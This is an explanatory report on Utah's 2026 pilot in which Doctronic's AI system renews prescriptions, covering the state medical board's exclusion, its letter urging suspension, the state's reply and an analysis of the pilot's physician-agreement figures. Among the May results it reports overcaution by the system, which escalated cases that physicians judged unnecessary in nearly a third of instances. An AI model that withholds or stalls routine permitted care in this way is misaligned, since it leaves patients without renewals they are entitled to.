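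The state could have told the Utah Medical Board about the pilot at the board's 20 November meeting, but the minutes cover only one doctor's disciplinary hearing and the schedule of future hearings. Several employees of the licensing division attended. Their director had signed the agreement four weeks earlier, though they may not have known about it.

The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), quoted Busse, Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the AI statute, and both of the company's founders. Oskowitz, one of the founders, was the only physician among them. The release did not mention the medical board or the licensing division, which had signed the agreement. It called the platform autonomous and described it as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills", but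 left out that a physician would review every renewal in Phase One.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports of the launch. If those reports followed the press release, board members had good reason to think software was already prescribing by itself.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2025) for 15 January went online on 17 December, before the pilot was announced on 6 January. It listed eight appointments with licensees who were facing or serving discipline, and two topics for discussion, a conference of the Federation of State Medical Boards and a letter from the International OCD Foundation. The board could change the agenda until 24 hours before the meeting, so it still had time to add the pilot after the announcement. Members may have discussed the news anyway,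 which the agenda would not show.

### The meeting on 19 March

The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for March listed "AI Office – Doctronic" as one of two discussion items, after six interviews with licensees on probation. According to the board's minutes, Boyd attended with Cam Bronson, a lawyer by training who is the AI office's head of policy and regulation.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce's account, in a letter that Boyd and Steinagel wrote a month later, Boyd told the board that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, and described its safeguards, including the physician's check in Phase One. By then, officials had also explained how they wanted the board to help while the pilot went ahead. Its members could look at the pilot's data with the state, comment on future proposals, and introduce the office to specialists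 who might review particular applications.

Smith, who said he was speaking only for himself, gave the Associated Press a blunter account, which ABC News published in July. He recalled the board being told "essentially" that the pilot was going ahead and that "you don't have a say in it". The word "essentially" suggests he was paraphrasing. The story doesn't include who told the board this or when, so he may not have been describing the March meeting.

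The two accounts are compatible. Officials offered the board a role in monitoring this pilot and vetting later ones, but no vote on whether this one should continue. Smith's version fairly describes the board's legal position, whatever tone the officials took.

Some time before the board's letter, officials also emailed members that they looked forward to involving them more in vetting and oversight. The Associated Press dates the letter to March, but the board dated it 20 April. The reporter may have confused the letter with the meeting.

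### Who reviewed the pilot before launch

The state has not named the medical professionals whom Boyd cited, but its officials have described their work in two places.

In the April letter, Steinagel and Boyd wrote that the review produced a large number of suggested changes and safeguards, "many of which" went into the pilot. That implies that some did not, but the letter does not identify them. Steinagel and Boyd also wrote that the AI office generally consults practising specialists in the relevant field, public health experts and regulators about health care applications.

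The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was slightly more specific in its May memorandum, but only about the formulary. It said that several Utah-licensed experts, each an "MD or PharmD" (a doctor of medicine or of pharmacy), had reviewed the drug list. It did not say how many were physicians. Doctronic mentions only "independent pharmacists" and the state's approval, and HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, credited independent pharmacists and state regulators. At least one physician probably took part, because the April letter refers to medical specialists, but the public accounts do not establish that, for example, a cardiologist reviewed the heart drugs.

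The office's current practice may explain why the reviewers remain anonymous. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), it invited health professionals to join a roster on these terms:

- The work is unpaid, and the office calls on reviewers as it needs them.
- Reviewers do not need a Utah licence.
- They assess a proposal of 20 to 50 pages in about a week, for clinical safety and potential benefit to public health.
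- They usually give their views in a meeting with one of the office's researchers, and written comments are optional.
- The office keeps their names from the company and the public unless they ask for credit.

The office issued this notice after the Doctronic pilot had begun, so the terms for the 2025 reviewers may have been different. If they were similar, there may be little written record of what the reviewers advised.

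There is a reasonable case for anonymity. Doctors can criticise a company's product more freely if the company will never know who they are, and busy clinicians may be more likely to volunteer. By contrast, the governor confirms the medical board's members, who meet in public under their own names, and anyone can read the minutes. When the state tells the public that medical professionals approved of a pilot's safeguards, that claim is much easier to check if the advice came from a board than from anonymous clinicians.

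The formulary gives one small indication of how thorough the review was. The reviewers had some drugs removed before launch, but flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban stayed on the list. After the launch, members of the medical board and the state's pharmacy board publicly raised concerns about drugs of both kinds. In May, following advice from clinical experts, the AI office proposed removing flecainide and screening patients on the anticoagulants for signs of bleeding before each renewal. It later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

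Judging the whole review by this would be unfair, since the list had about 190 drugs and doctors can disagree about which ones belong on it. But members of the two licensing boards spotted a problem that the state later accepted, and the state could have consulted them before the launch.

### The five-member panel

The Associated Press reported in July that "a five-member board of AI specialists, none of whom are doctors" was overseeing the pilot. This makes it sound as though Utah set up a board specifically to supervise Doctronic and put no clinicians on it. The story doesn't name the board or its members.

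The Doctronic agreement does not provide for such a panel, and the AI office does not mention one in its public account of how it reviews and supervises pilots. The agreement leaves supervision to the office, in consultation with the licensing division.

The panel was most likely the AI office's own staff. According to the Associated Press, its members said they had "implemented numerous safeguards", which is the office's job. In November 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* page listed nine people and identified none as a physician. Boyd is a mathematician, and one of the two heads of research specialises in mathematical models of social systems. Others come from law, finance and public policy, so "AI specialists" would describe the whole team only loosely.

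Nine is too many to match the story, but the office may have been smaller in the summer. The Utah Medical Board's minutes for 18 June, less than three weeks before the story, list six guests from the AI office. The later staff page lists one of them as a legal intern, which leaves five. The match may be a coincidence, since other employees may not have attended that day. But five office employees fit the story better than a separate panel that neither the contract nor the office mentions.

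If this is right, the Associated Press described the office accurately but gave it a misleading name. No physician appears to have held a post in the state office that ran the pilot, though its staff took advice from clinicians and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal.

### The advisory group

Physicians are much better represented in the AI office's advisory group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 people, including 12 physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant and a nurse. The other six include a health care lawyer, a partner in a venture capital firm and Jennifer Dailey-Provost, the minority whip of the Utah House of Representatives. Mello, the Stanford law professor who has published an analysis of the Doctronic agreement, is also a member.

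Four of the group's 21 members work at Intermountain Health, four at the University of Utah and three at Stanford. None of them sits on the medical board.

The group's role is to examine proposals for clinical appropriateness, help write standards of evidence, and suggest safeguards or legislation. The office says that members advise while it "makes every decision about whether a pilot goes forward". Technically, it shares that decision with the head of the licensing division, who must also sign.

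State officials showed the medical board a partial list of the group's members, with 12 names, in a slide presentation, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. According to the slides, the state had already removed one drug from Doctronic's formulary, so the presentation dates from well after the launch. It is good evidence that doctors were advising the office by mid-2026, but does not show that the group had examined Doctronic's proposal in 2025.

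The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that it puts "any clinical AI pilot" through four steps before approval, including review by the advisory group and discussion with the medical board's AI working group. The board formed that working group only in 2026, so Doctronic cannot have gone through the procedure as described. Its October 2025 review was probably a more informal version of the first two steps.

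The table shows how little of the medical advice came from anyone with a vote.

| Body | Members | Part in the Doctronic pilot | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI office and licensing division | State officials | Signed the agreement and monitor the pilot | Decide jointly whether to approve a pilot |
| Pre-launch reviewers | Unnamed medical professionals, including doctors or pharmacists | Suggested safeguards and the removal of some drugs | Advised |
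| Five-member panel | AI specialists, none of them a doctor; probably the AI office's staff | Overseeing the pilot in July 2026 | The AI office's own powers, if its members are staff |
| Advisory group | 21 people, 12 of them physicians | No clear role before launch | Advises |
| Medical board | 14 clinicians and members of the public | Discussed the pilot with the AI office on 19 March 2026 | Advises |

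### Why the state left the board out

The state does not dispute that it launched the pilot without consulting the board. In their April letter responding to the complaint, Steinagel and Boyd described the board as advisory and pointed to the other medical professionals who had reviewed the pilot. They did not directly explain why the board's members had not been consulted beforehand.

Boyd came closer to giving a reason in interviews. Six days before he met the board, he warned in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) that regulators can get stuck "because regulation tends to move slowly". He wanted innovators to proceed without waiting years for the government, while the state still managed the risks to the public. He later told Fierce Healthcare that the programme helps the state respond to AI in "an agile manner". Both times he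 was explaining why Utah has a sandbox, and he did not say that consulting the medical board would have taken too long.

The rest is inference. The AI statute required the office to consult the relevant agency, and the licensing division filled that role. Once Steinagel was involved, officials probably felt they had the profession's regulator on their side and did not need to ask the board as well.

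This puts much of the responsibility on the licensing division. The board addressed its April letter to the AI office, but the board exists to advise the division. Its statutory duties include recommending policy to the division's director, and Steinagel could have asked for a recommendation before he signed.

Habit may have played a part. The division mostly brings the board cases about individual licensees, as the January and March agendas show. A contract with a software company was unlike the usual agenda items, although it concerned the board's main subject, who may practise medicine.

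The board's timetable is a weaker explanation. The board normally meets every two months, but it met between the signing and the launch, so a short consultation need not have delayed the pilot. A serious consultation might have, because members could have asked for evidence about renewals or for changes to the formulary, and the talks could have lasted months. Officials may have wanted to avoid that, but neither the April letter nor Boyd's interviews confirm this guess about their motives.

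Doctronic's proposal, which the state attached to the contract, did include the board, but gave it a role only after the launch.

Confidentiality could have made it harder to consult the medical board before the launch, because the agreement commits the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to treating Doctronic's application as a protected record, and the board usually meets in public. But the office did consult outside reviewers, and it now warns applicants on its *Contact Us* page that it may share their applications with licensing boards. Steinagel and Boyd did not cite confidentiality as a reason for not consulting the board.

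The board's members wrote in April that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have people with medical backgrounds review proposals. They gave no evidence of a financial motive, and Steinagel and Boyd denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances. The state's account of the pre-launch review also contradicts the suggestion that nobody with medical training had looked at the proposal.

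Officials probably went ahead without the board because the law did not clearly require them to ask it, they already had their own reviewers, and they worked in a programme meant to let companies start sooner. This could have happened without a deliberate plan to exclude the board.

That does not make launching without the board a good decision. The AI office now says publicly that the board is "well placed to tell us where a pilot's oversight is thin". The board could have done this equally well in October 2025, when its comments could have changed the agreement before any patient used the service.

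Board members kept raising their exclusion from the launch after the March meeting. The Utah Medical Board's minutes for 21 May record that Craig Davis, the vice-chair, and Jonathan Olsen objected to how the state had launched the pilot and wanted the AI office to communicate with the board when it reviewed and tested other pilots. In June James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the work had started from "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The state's descriptions of the pre-launch review support him, since they mostly cover safeguards and drugs to remove. The medical board would probably have first asked whether software should renew prescriptions at all, and would normally have done so in public.

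## April and May 2026: the board asks for a halt and the state refuses

At the March meeting, several members of the medical board told Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, that the pilot was essentially practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). They objected to a company renewing prescriptions for patients it had never seen and worried about who would be liable if a renewal went wrong. Some also had concerns about particular drugs on the list. Boyd told them that individual doctors could not opt out because the service was a "direct-to-consumer offering" and patients could choose for themselves. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

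Boyd's answer on opting out matters because doctors sometimes limit refills so that a patient has to come back for a check. A patient who can get another 90 days' supply from a website can skip that visit, and the doctor will at best learn about the renewal afterwards.

The board's next regular meeting was not until 21 May. Eleven members put their objections in writing a month before it.

### The letter of 20 April

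The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office on the licensing division's letterhead. The members said that they supported the legislature's wish to explore AI, but that overseeing renewals was clinical work for licensed practitioners. They complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting them, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first. They strongly recommended that the programme be "immediately suspended pending further discussion" and offered to help the AI office find safe ways to use AI in medicine.

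The last three words of the recommendation made it milder than some headlines suggested. The members wanted a pause, while Fierce Healthcare's headline was *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. But they did not say what would end the pause. They named no drugs to remove, no evidence they wanted to see and no date, so the state had little to negotiate over.

Eight of the board's nine physicians and all three physician assistants signed. The three members who did not sign were Spencer Pierson, a physician, and the two public members, Grant Madsen and Rachel MacKay.

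News reports disagree about the number of doctors and the date of the letter. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) referred to 11 doctors on the board, and Fierce Healthcare counted 14 physicians. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried dated the letter to March. Deseret News (2026) reported that the board sent it on a Friday, which would have been 24 April, three days after the state replied. The letter is dated Monday, 20 April, and the state gave the same date in its reply.

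### Does every renewal need a clinician?

The members' main clinical claim was that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Without these, they warned, patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

Taken literally, the claim goes too far, because pharmacists dispense many refills without anybody reassessing the patient. It makes much more sense for renewals.

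Mark Steinagel, the licensing division's director, and Boyd answered for the Utah Department of Commerce on 21 April. They wrote that the system must carry out a "comprehensive medical assessment" in every phase, and the steps they listed match the board's concerns fairly closely.

| What the board said a renewal involves | What the state said the system does | Where a problem could remain |
|---|---|---|
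| Adjusting doses safely | May not change a treatment plan; sends complex cases to a physician | The system must first recognise that the dose may be wrong |
| Monitoring side effects | Screens for new side effects | The patient may not notice one, or may not connect it with the drug |
| Checking for contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe) | Confirms allergies; sends cases with conflicting information to a physician | The patient may have an undiagnosed condition or fail to mention one |
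| Checking for new drug interactions | Analyses interactions | Some medicines may be missing from both the pharmacy data and the patient's answers |
| Making sure the drug still works | Evaluates continued effectiveness | This may take a measurement or a laboratory test |

The state's answer is strongest on interactions, because software is good at comparing a list of drugs with a database. It is weaker on contraindications, as Smith's example of blood thinners shows. He told the Associated Press in the same July story that these drugs can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their "medical history or situation has changed".

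Suppose a man has taken apixaban, one of the blood thinners on the formulary, for a year and now has an ulcer. The pharmacy network shows the same drug and dose as before. The system should send him to a physician if he mentions the ulcer, but if he thinks it's indigestion and doesn't bring it up, his request looks routine. Smith said at the board's May meeting that AI can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out both on purpose and by accident.

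A doctor who renews a prescription over the phone also has to rely on the patient's answers, but a patient's regular doctor usually has a chart to check them against and can order a test or ask the patient to come in. The board therefore had a good case for stricter checks on drugs such as anticoagulants, but a weaker one for applying the same rule to all 190 or so drugs on the list. The AI office seems to have accepted the argument for stricter checks on anticoagulants, since its May proposals included screening patients who take them for bleeding.

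Steinagel and Boyd's most direct answer to the warning about "months or years" was that patients must see a physician, in person or by telehealth, "at regular intervals". Neither their reply nor the contract specifies the length of those intervals.

The board did not discuss what happens to patients who cannot get a renewal in time. Leana Wen, an emergency physician, wrote in The Washington Post that some people put off the visit they need and go without drugs for conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, as quoted by Deseret News. In a blog post quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, called the status quo "the biggest risk" and cited 125,000 deaths a year from people not taking their medication as they should. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also miss doses when they forget, cannot afford a drug or dislike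 its side effects.

In their reply, Steinagel and Boyd defended the pilot as safe. They did not use the argument about access or claim that suspending the pilot would harm anyone.

### A defence that ends with Phase One

In their reply, Steinagel and Boyd gave one reason for refusing to suspend the pilot. They wrote that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because it was still in Phase One, in which a licensed physician reviews every decision.

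This is a good answer to a demand for *immediate* suspension. A doctor was authorising each renewal, as the board had said should happen. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026). Phase One was also not about to end. Deseret News, citing Telehealth.org, reported in late April that the system still had to reach 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes.

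Boyd had described the physician's review to the board in March, but the members did not mention it in their letter or explain why it was inadequate. This was the letter's biggest weakness, because it let the state answer as though the members had misunderstood the pilot.

The board could reasonably have argued that physician review can miss the software's errors. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, have generally not met the patient, and start from information the software collected. In the case of the man with the ulcer, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the software did. Steinagel and Boyd wrote that every disagreement between the system and a physician gets further analysis and a risk rating under "an established academic scoring procedure", which is useful but will not catch a case in which both are wrong.

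More seriously, the state's reason for refusing applies only to Phase One. In Phase Two a physician reviews the renewal soon after the system issues it, and in Phase Three physicians review only random samples. If the pilot is safe enough to continue because physicians review renewals before they are sent, the state will need a different defence for the later phases.

Steinagel and Boyd openly described the later phases and said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before reaching them. They did not define that phrase or promise to show the board the evidence before allowing the pilot to advance. For members who thought that software should never renew a prescription by itself, the reply only postponed the disagreement. Doctronic's founders wrote in the same blog post that the company would "earn the right to operate fully autonomously".

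Neither side proposed a fairly obvious compromise in its letter. The state could have kept Phase One running and agreed not to start Phase Two until the board had seen the results and given its advice. Patients would have kept the service, a doctor would have continued to check each renewal, and the state would have kept the final decision.

### Consultation and money

Steinagel and Boyd answered the complaint about consultation by pointing to the review before launch. But they did not say what the reviewers had concluded overall, and a reviewer can suggest many safeguards and still think a project is a bad idea. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when KUER asked about the reviewers' overall conclusion.

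In a separate, blunter statement to KUER, the department said that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" and that state law did not require anyone to consult the board. The department was right about the law in force when the parties signed the agreement. "Misperceptions" fairly describes some of the letter, such as the wrong date for the agreement, but it poorly describes Smith's concern about changed medical histories, which is a disagreement about how much a questionnaire can catch.

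The charge about money was the weakest part of the letter. The members stated it as a fact ("that is precisely what occurred here") but offered no evidence. Steinagel and Boyd denied it under its own heading, and the board produced nothing to contradict them. Steinagel and Boyd also wrote that the state and the department "do not promote any private company", which is harder to accept after the January press release about a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic. But publicity is not a financial motive, and the accusation probably hurt the board by giving officials something easy to rebut.

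Calling the board advisory was accurate but did not answer the criticism, because an advisory board can reasonably complain when nobody asks for its advice until after the decision has been made.

In their reply, Steinagel and Boyd repeated the March offer to involve the board in reviewing data, vetting future proposals and finding specialists. They also offered to send AI office staff to board meetings regularly. This gave the members much of what they had asked for on future pilots, but they would only see Doctronic's results and had no agreed part in deciding whether it moved to the next phase.

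The data offered would not have settled the clinical argument either. In its reply, the state singled out how often physicians agreed with the system and how often the system referred cases to a physician. A high agreement rate is reassuring if the physician has better information than the software, but much less so if both rely on the same answers from the patient. Testing the board's warning would require following patients after their renewals to find out how many had a complication or had their treatment changed at the next visit.

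### The footnote on open meetings

Steinagel and Boyd also questioned whether the board should have sent the letter. In a footnote, they wrote that such letters and recommendations "may only come out of public meetings". They added that doing business elsewhere sidesteps the intent of the Open and Public Meetings Act, the state law that requires public bodies to deliberate and act openly.

The law applies to the medical board. Utah Code's *52-4-103 Definitions* (2024) treats an advisory body as a public body only if it also has authority to make decisions about the public's business. The board has that authority in its other work, such as setting the passing score for examinations. The state's notice for the May meeting, the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Medical Licensing Board Meeting* (2026), also lists it as a public body.

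Utah Code's *Open and Public Meetings Act* sets several rules that matter here:

- A public body must give at least 24 hours' notice of a meeting, with the date, time, place and agenda.
- The agenda must describe each topic with "reasonable specificity". Except in an emergency meeting, the body may not take final action on a topic that the notice left out.
- The body must keep minutes and, with few exceptions, a recording.
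- In unforeseen and urgent circumstances it may meet with less notice, if somebody has tried to notify every member and a majority approves the meeting.
- Members who make up a quorum (a simple majority, so eight of the board's fourteen) may not act together outside a meeting to "predetermine" an action that the body will take at one.

A court can void a final action that breaks the rules on notice, openness or predetermination, but only if somebody sues within 90 days. Such an action is not automatically void, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Open & Public Meetings*.

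Under these rules, the footnote was only partly right. It cited section 52-4-102, which states the law's purpose, but a court cannot void an action for a breach of that section. The rule on predetermination looks more relevant, since eleven members are well over a quorum. But according to the text in FindLaw's *Predetermining public body action prohibited* (2025), that rule concerns an action to be taken "at a meeting", and neither letter mentions a planned vote.

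The members may not have held a "meeting" in the legal sense either. The definition requires that someone with the proper authority convene a gathering to do the body's business. If the members passed a letter around for signatures, that does not obviously qualify, and the law expressly allows them to send one another electronic messages between meetings.

The footnote had a better point about whether the letter spoke for the board. Eleven clinicians signed as the Utah Medical Licensing Board and called suspending the pilot the board's "strong recommendation", apparently without a vote. They could have written to the state in their own names. A public debate would have let people hear the members' reasons, including those of the three who did not sign. It need not have caused much delay, since a special meeting requires only a day's notice.

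The criticism was still awkward coming from these two officials. They had signed the Doctronic agreement in October, and the public did not hear about it until January. This broke no open-meetings rule, because agency heads signing a contract are not a public body under the law. But the board had at least published its disagreement before the state made its next decision on the pilot.

### The meeting on 21 May

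On 22 April, the day after the state's reply, the Utah Medical Licensing Board posted an agenda for its May meeting. The agenda listed "AI Office Discussion" near the end, after six interviews with licensees on probation. The board's *2nd Agenda* (2026), posted on 12 May, moved the discussion ahead of the interviews and gave it most of the first hour.

Margaret Busse, the Commerce Department's executive director, attended with Steinagel, Boyd and Robert Wing, an assistant attorney general. According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, Busse explained the state's approach to AI and Steinagel responded to the concerns about Doctronic. Wing then went over the Open and Public Meetings Act and its emergency exception with the members. Boyd described how the pilots had changed since the board complained.

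The state had refused to stop the pilot but was changing it while the dispute continued. The minutes do not list those changes, but slides that the state prepared for a discussion with the board mention outside validation of Doctronic's reported data, better use of patients' health records, and clearer terms on liability.

James Sutton, one of the physician assistants who had signed the letter, asked whether the board could introduce and vote on it that day. William Hamilton, a physician, moved to ratify "the letter of concern" and enter it into the record. Jonathan Olsen, an osteopathic physician, seconded the motion, and it passed unanimously.

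Olsen then proposed a meeting with the AI office to review the AI pilots and discuss how to regulate them safely. Nicole Clark, a physician, and Madsen had already said they liked the idea, provided the meeting had a set agenda and a purpose. This motion also passed unanimously, and the meeting took place on 18 June.

The members explained their positions on the letter only after they had ratified it. Craig Davis, the vice-chair, asked them to discuss openly why they had or had not signed. MacKay and Madsen gave their reasons for not signing, but the minutes do not include them. Pierson, the third member who had not signed, was absent.

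The attendance list appears to show nine members present, seven of whom had signed the letter in April. If so, MacKay and Madsen either voted to ratify a letter they had declined to sign, or did not vote. They may have agreed with its substance but disliked how the others had produced it, or seen ratification mainly as a way to put it on the record. The minutes don't favor either explanation.

The signatories did not oppose AI in general. Hamilton said that he appreciated its integration into medicine but was concerned about the state's approach. Clark, who teaches medical residents, talked about ways AI can help and the need for balance. Davis described the information that would ease his concerns, which the April letter had not done, but the minutes again omit the details.

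### What the ratification changed

The vote answered the strongest objection in the footnote. The board had now adopted the letter as a recommendation in public, with a quorum and minutes, so the state could no longer treat it as the work of eleven individuals. As a recommendation, the letter also fitted better with the board's statutory duty to recommend policy to the division's director. It was addressed to the AI office, but Steinagel was at the meeting.

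The ratification vote gave the board no new power over the pilot. Steinagel could still reject the recommendation, and the AI office could let Doctronic continue. Neither had to suspend the service while considering the vote, or even send another written answer.

The vote may also have been legally defective, because the published agenda listed only "AI Office Discussion". It did not mention Doctronic, the letter or a vote, although the March agenda had named the company. Somebody who wanted to speak for or against a suspension might not have realised that the board would take a position that day. But the law requires notice of the topic, not the wording of every motion, and a letter to the AI office about one of its pilots fits that topic reasonably well.

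The emergency exception would have been little help, because the board was discussing a month-old letter at a regular meeting and the minutes do not show that anyone invoked the exception. Sutton asked during the meeting whether a vote was possible, which suggests that the result was not predetermined, though a critic could have argued that the eleven signatures had already decided it. It is also doubtful that a nonbinding recommendation counts as a "final action". In any case, the 90-day period for filing a lawsuit ended on 19 August 2026.

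The board ratified the letter unchanged and so also adopted its mistakes, including the wrong date for the agreement and the unsupported charge about money. The request had also become harder to interpret, because in April the members had wanted a suspension "pending further discussion", and they spent much of the morning before the May vote in discussion with the officials responsible. They could have replaced the April text with specific conditions for Phase Two, but the minutes show no such proposal.

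The second vote had more practical effect than the first. The board could not make the state suspend the pilot, but it could get a meeting about AI pilots because Steinagel and Boyd had offered in April to send staff to its meetings.

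## January to autumn 2026: what the pilot's data show

When Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, nobody had published figures on how well the company's system renewed prescriptions. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded such data before the launch. Doctronic's own scientists had studied the system's use in urgent-care visits, and Medical Economics reported that their study helped officials decide to go ahead.

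### Doctronic's study of 500 telehealth visits

The company released the study in July 2025. Its scientists gave the AI system the records of 500 telehealth visits and compared its conclusions with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients. The diagnoses matched in 81% of cases (usually rounded to 80% in news reports) and the treatment plans in 99.2%.

These percentages equal 405 matching diagnoses and 496 matching plans. The system and the clinician therefore disagreed about the diagnosis in 95 cases, but in at least 91 of those they still chose compatible treatments. Different diagnoses often lead to the same advice. If a doctor diagnoses a cold and the software diagnoses a mild viral sinus infection, both will probably recommend rest and something for the pain. Plans are therefore easier to match than diagnoses, especially in urgent care, where many complaints are minor.

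The study did not test renewals, and independent reviewers had not checked the paper when the Associated Press described it in July 2026. Doctronic said then that it would publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year, but none appears to have come out by early December.

Stanford law professor Michelle Mello made a similar complaint in March. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of her commentary, there was little information about how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation.

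### The first monthly reports

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave its first public account of the results about three months after the service went live. By then it had received two monthly reports from Doctronic, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

Doctronic had also analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, grading each as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The AI office described the grading method, without naming it, as "a previously published medical risk rating framework". In their April letter to the medical board, Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd called it an established academic procedure, also without naming it.

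The scale's name matters because risk scales measure different things. Some grade how badly a patient could be hurt, some how likely the harm is, and some combine the two. "Minor-to-moderate" might mean a small chance of a bleed or a high chance of a headache. Without the name, an outside doctor cannot grade the same cases on the same scale to check the company's grades. Such a check would be useful because the company has an interest in the result.

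The grades covered disagreements about whether to renew a prescription. In Phase One a physician settled each disagreement before anything went to a pharmacy, so the grades are estimates of what might have happened if the system had acted alone. Some later accounts were unclear about this, including Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, which applied the grades to "reported incidents".

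The AI office wrote in this update that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about overall performance, and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. People had told it that they liked the round-the-clock service, immediate answers and choice of languages, and some pharmacists found the service convenient. The state had been less cautious in April, when it assured the board that the pilot was operating safely. Two monthly reports were not enough to show that the software itself was safe.

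Outside security testers found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot, but the Utah service has separate safeguards, including hard stops against dispensing controlled substances.

### The results published in May

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both reported them as percentages, without the number of cases. The table shows what those percentages would mean for 1,000 typical requests.

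| What happened | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information | 9% of recommended renewals | 65 |
| Neither the first nor a second physician found renewal appropriate | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| The system sent the case to a physician instead | 28% of requests | 280 |
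| The physician agreed that this was necessary | 69% of escalated cases | 193 |
| The physician thought it overly cautious | 31% of escalated cases | 87 |

The results have no separate category for denials. When the system did not recommend a renewal, it escalated the case to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work.

Adding the two kinds of agreement gives 848 cases in 1,000, an overall agreement rate of about 85%. That is lower than either of the figures in the headlines because agreement was lower on the escalated cases. If the physicians would have renewed all 87 of the cases where they thought the system was overcautious, they favored renewal in 742 cases out of 1,000, and software that recommended renewal for every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's system did about 11 percentage points better than that, a smaller margin than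 the 91% figure suggests.

The 720 renewals the system recommended matter most for safety, since an unnecessary escalation usually wastes only time. The state reported two agreement rates for these renewals, 91% and 97%. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and agreed with the system about two-thirds of the time. The 97% rate counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought it was.

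No one reported sending a second physician the renewals that the first had approved, so the second review behind the 97% figure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In Doctronic's favor, doctors do disagree with one another about renewals, and a request for more information is not a finding that the drug is unsafe. But 91% is the better estimate of how often one physician, reading the file once, agreed with the system's recommendation.

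According to TechTarget, the doubtful physicians asked for things like confirmatory laboratory results. The medical board had objected in April that renewals require this sort of reassessment, and some of the physicians reviewing for the company evidently agreed.

No one can work out a margin of error without the number of cases. If the 91% came from 50 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be up to eight percentage points higher or lower. With 500, the margin would be two to three points.

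### "As often as they agree with each other"

The AI office gave the board a more favourable reading of the data in slides for what was most likely the June meeting. It reported that clinicians were agreeing with the system's recommendations "as often as they agree with each other", and described the risk in cases of disagreement as generally mild.

If this is right, it's a good reason not to expect 100% agreement. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 files and reach the same decision on 90 of them. If the software's decisions also match each doctor's on 90 files, then by this measure it differs from the doctors no more than they differ from each other.

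But the slides do not include a figure for how often the doctors agreed with each other, and the May results are a poor basis for estimating one. The second physicians reviewed the contested cases, which are presumably the hardest, and overruled the first physician in most of them. To measure agreement properly, two doctors would need to review the same random sample of files, with neither knowing what the other or the system had decided. The AI office may have done this, but its slides do not describe how it made the comparison.

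The software could also agree with doctors as often, on average, as a colleague would, yet make different kinds of mistakes. Two doctors may disagree over whether an eight-month-old blood test is recent enough. If the software makes fewer errors of judgement but sometimes overlooks an obvious danger, the agreement rate could be the same and the risk much greater.

The office also told the board that the system was "generally showing overcaution, which is good". The May figures support the claim of overcaution, since physicians thought nearly a third of the escalations were unnecessary. In the data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, the office wrote that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". Doctronic sounded more eager, with co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a surgeon, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system"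 to approve more medications.

The earlier results might not hold after tuning. The 91% agreement rate was measured on a system that passed 28% of its cases to a doctor. A version that passed on only 20% would decide some of the harder cases itself, and physicians might not agree with those decisions as often.

### The figures to September

The most recent numbers come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the public radio station KUER published the numbers on 22 October. According to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Azra Bihorac's Nonalgorithmic article summarising the report, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the system over a safety concern.

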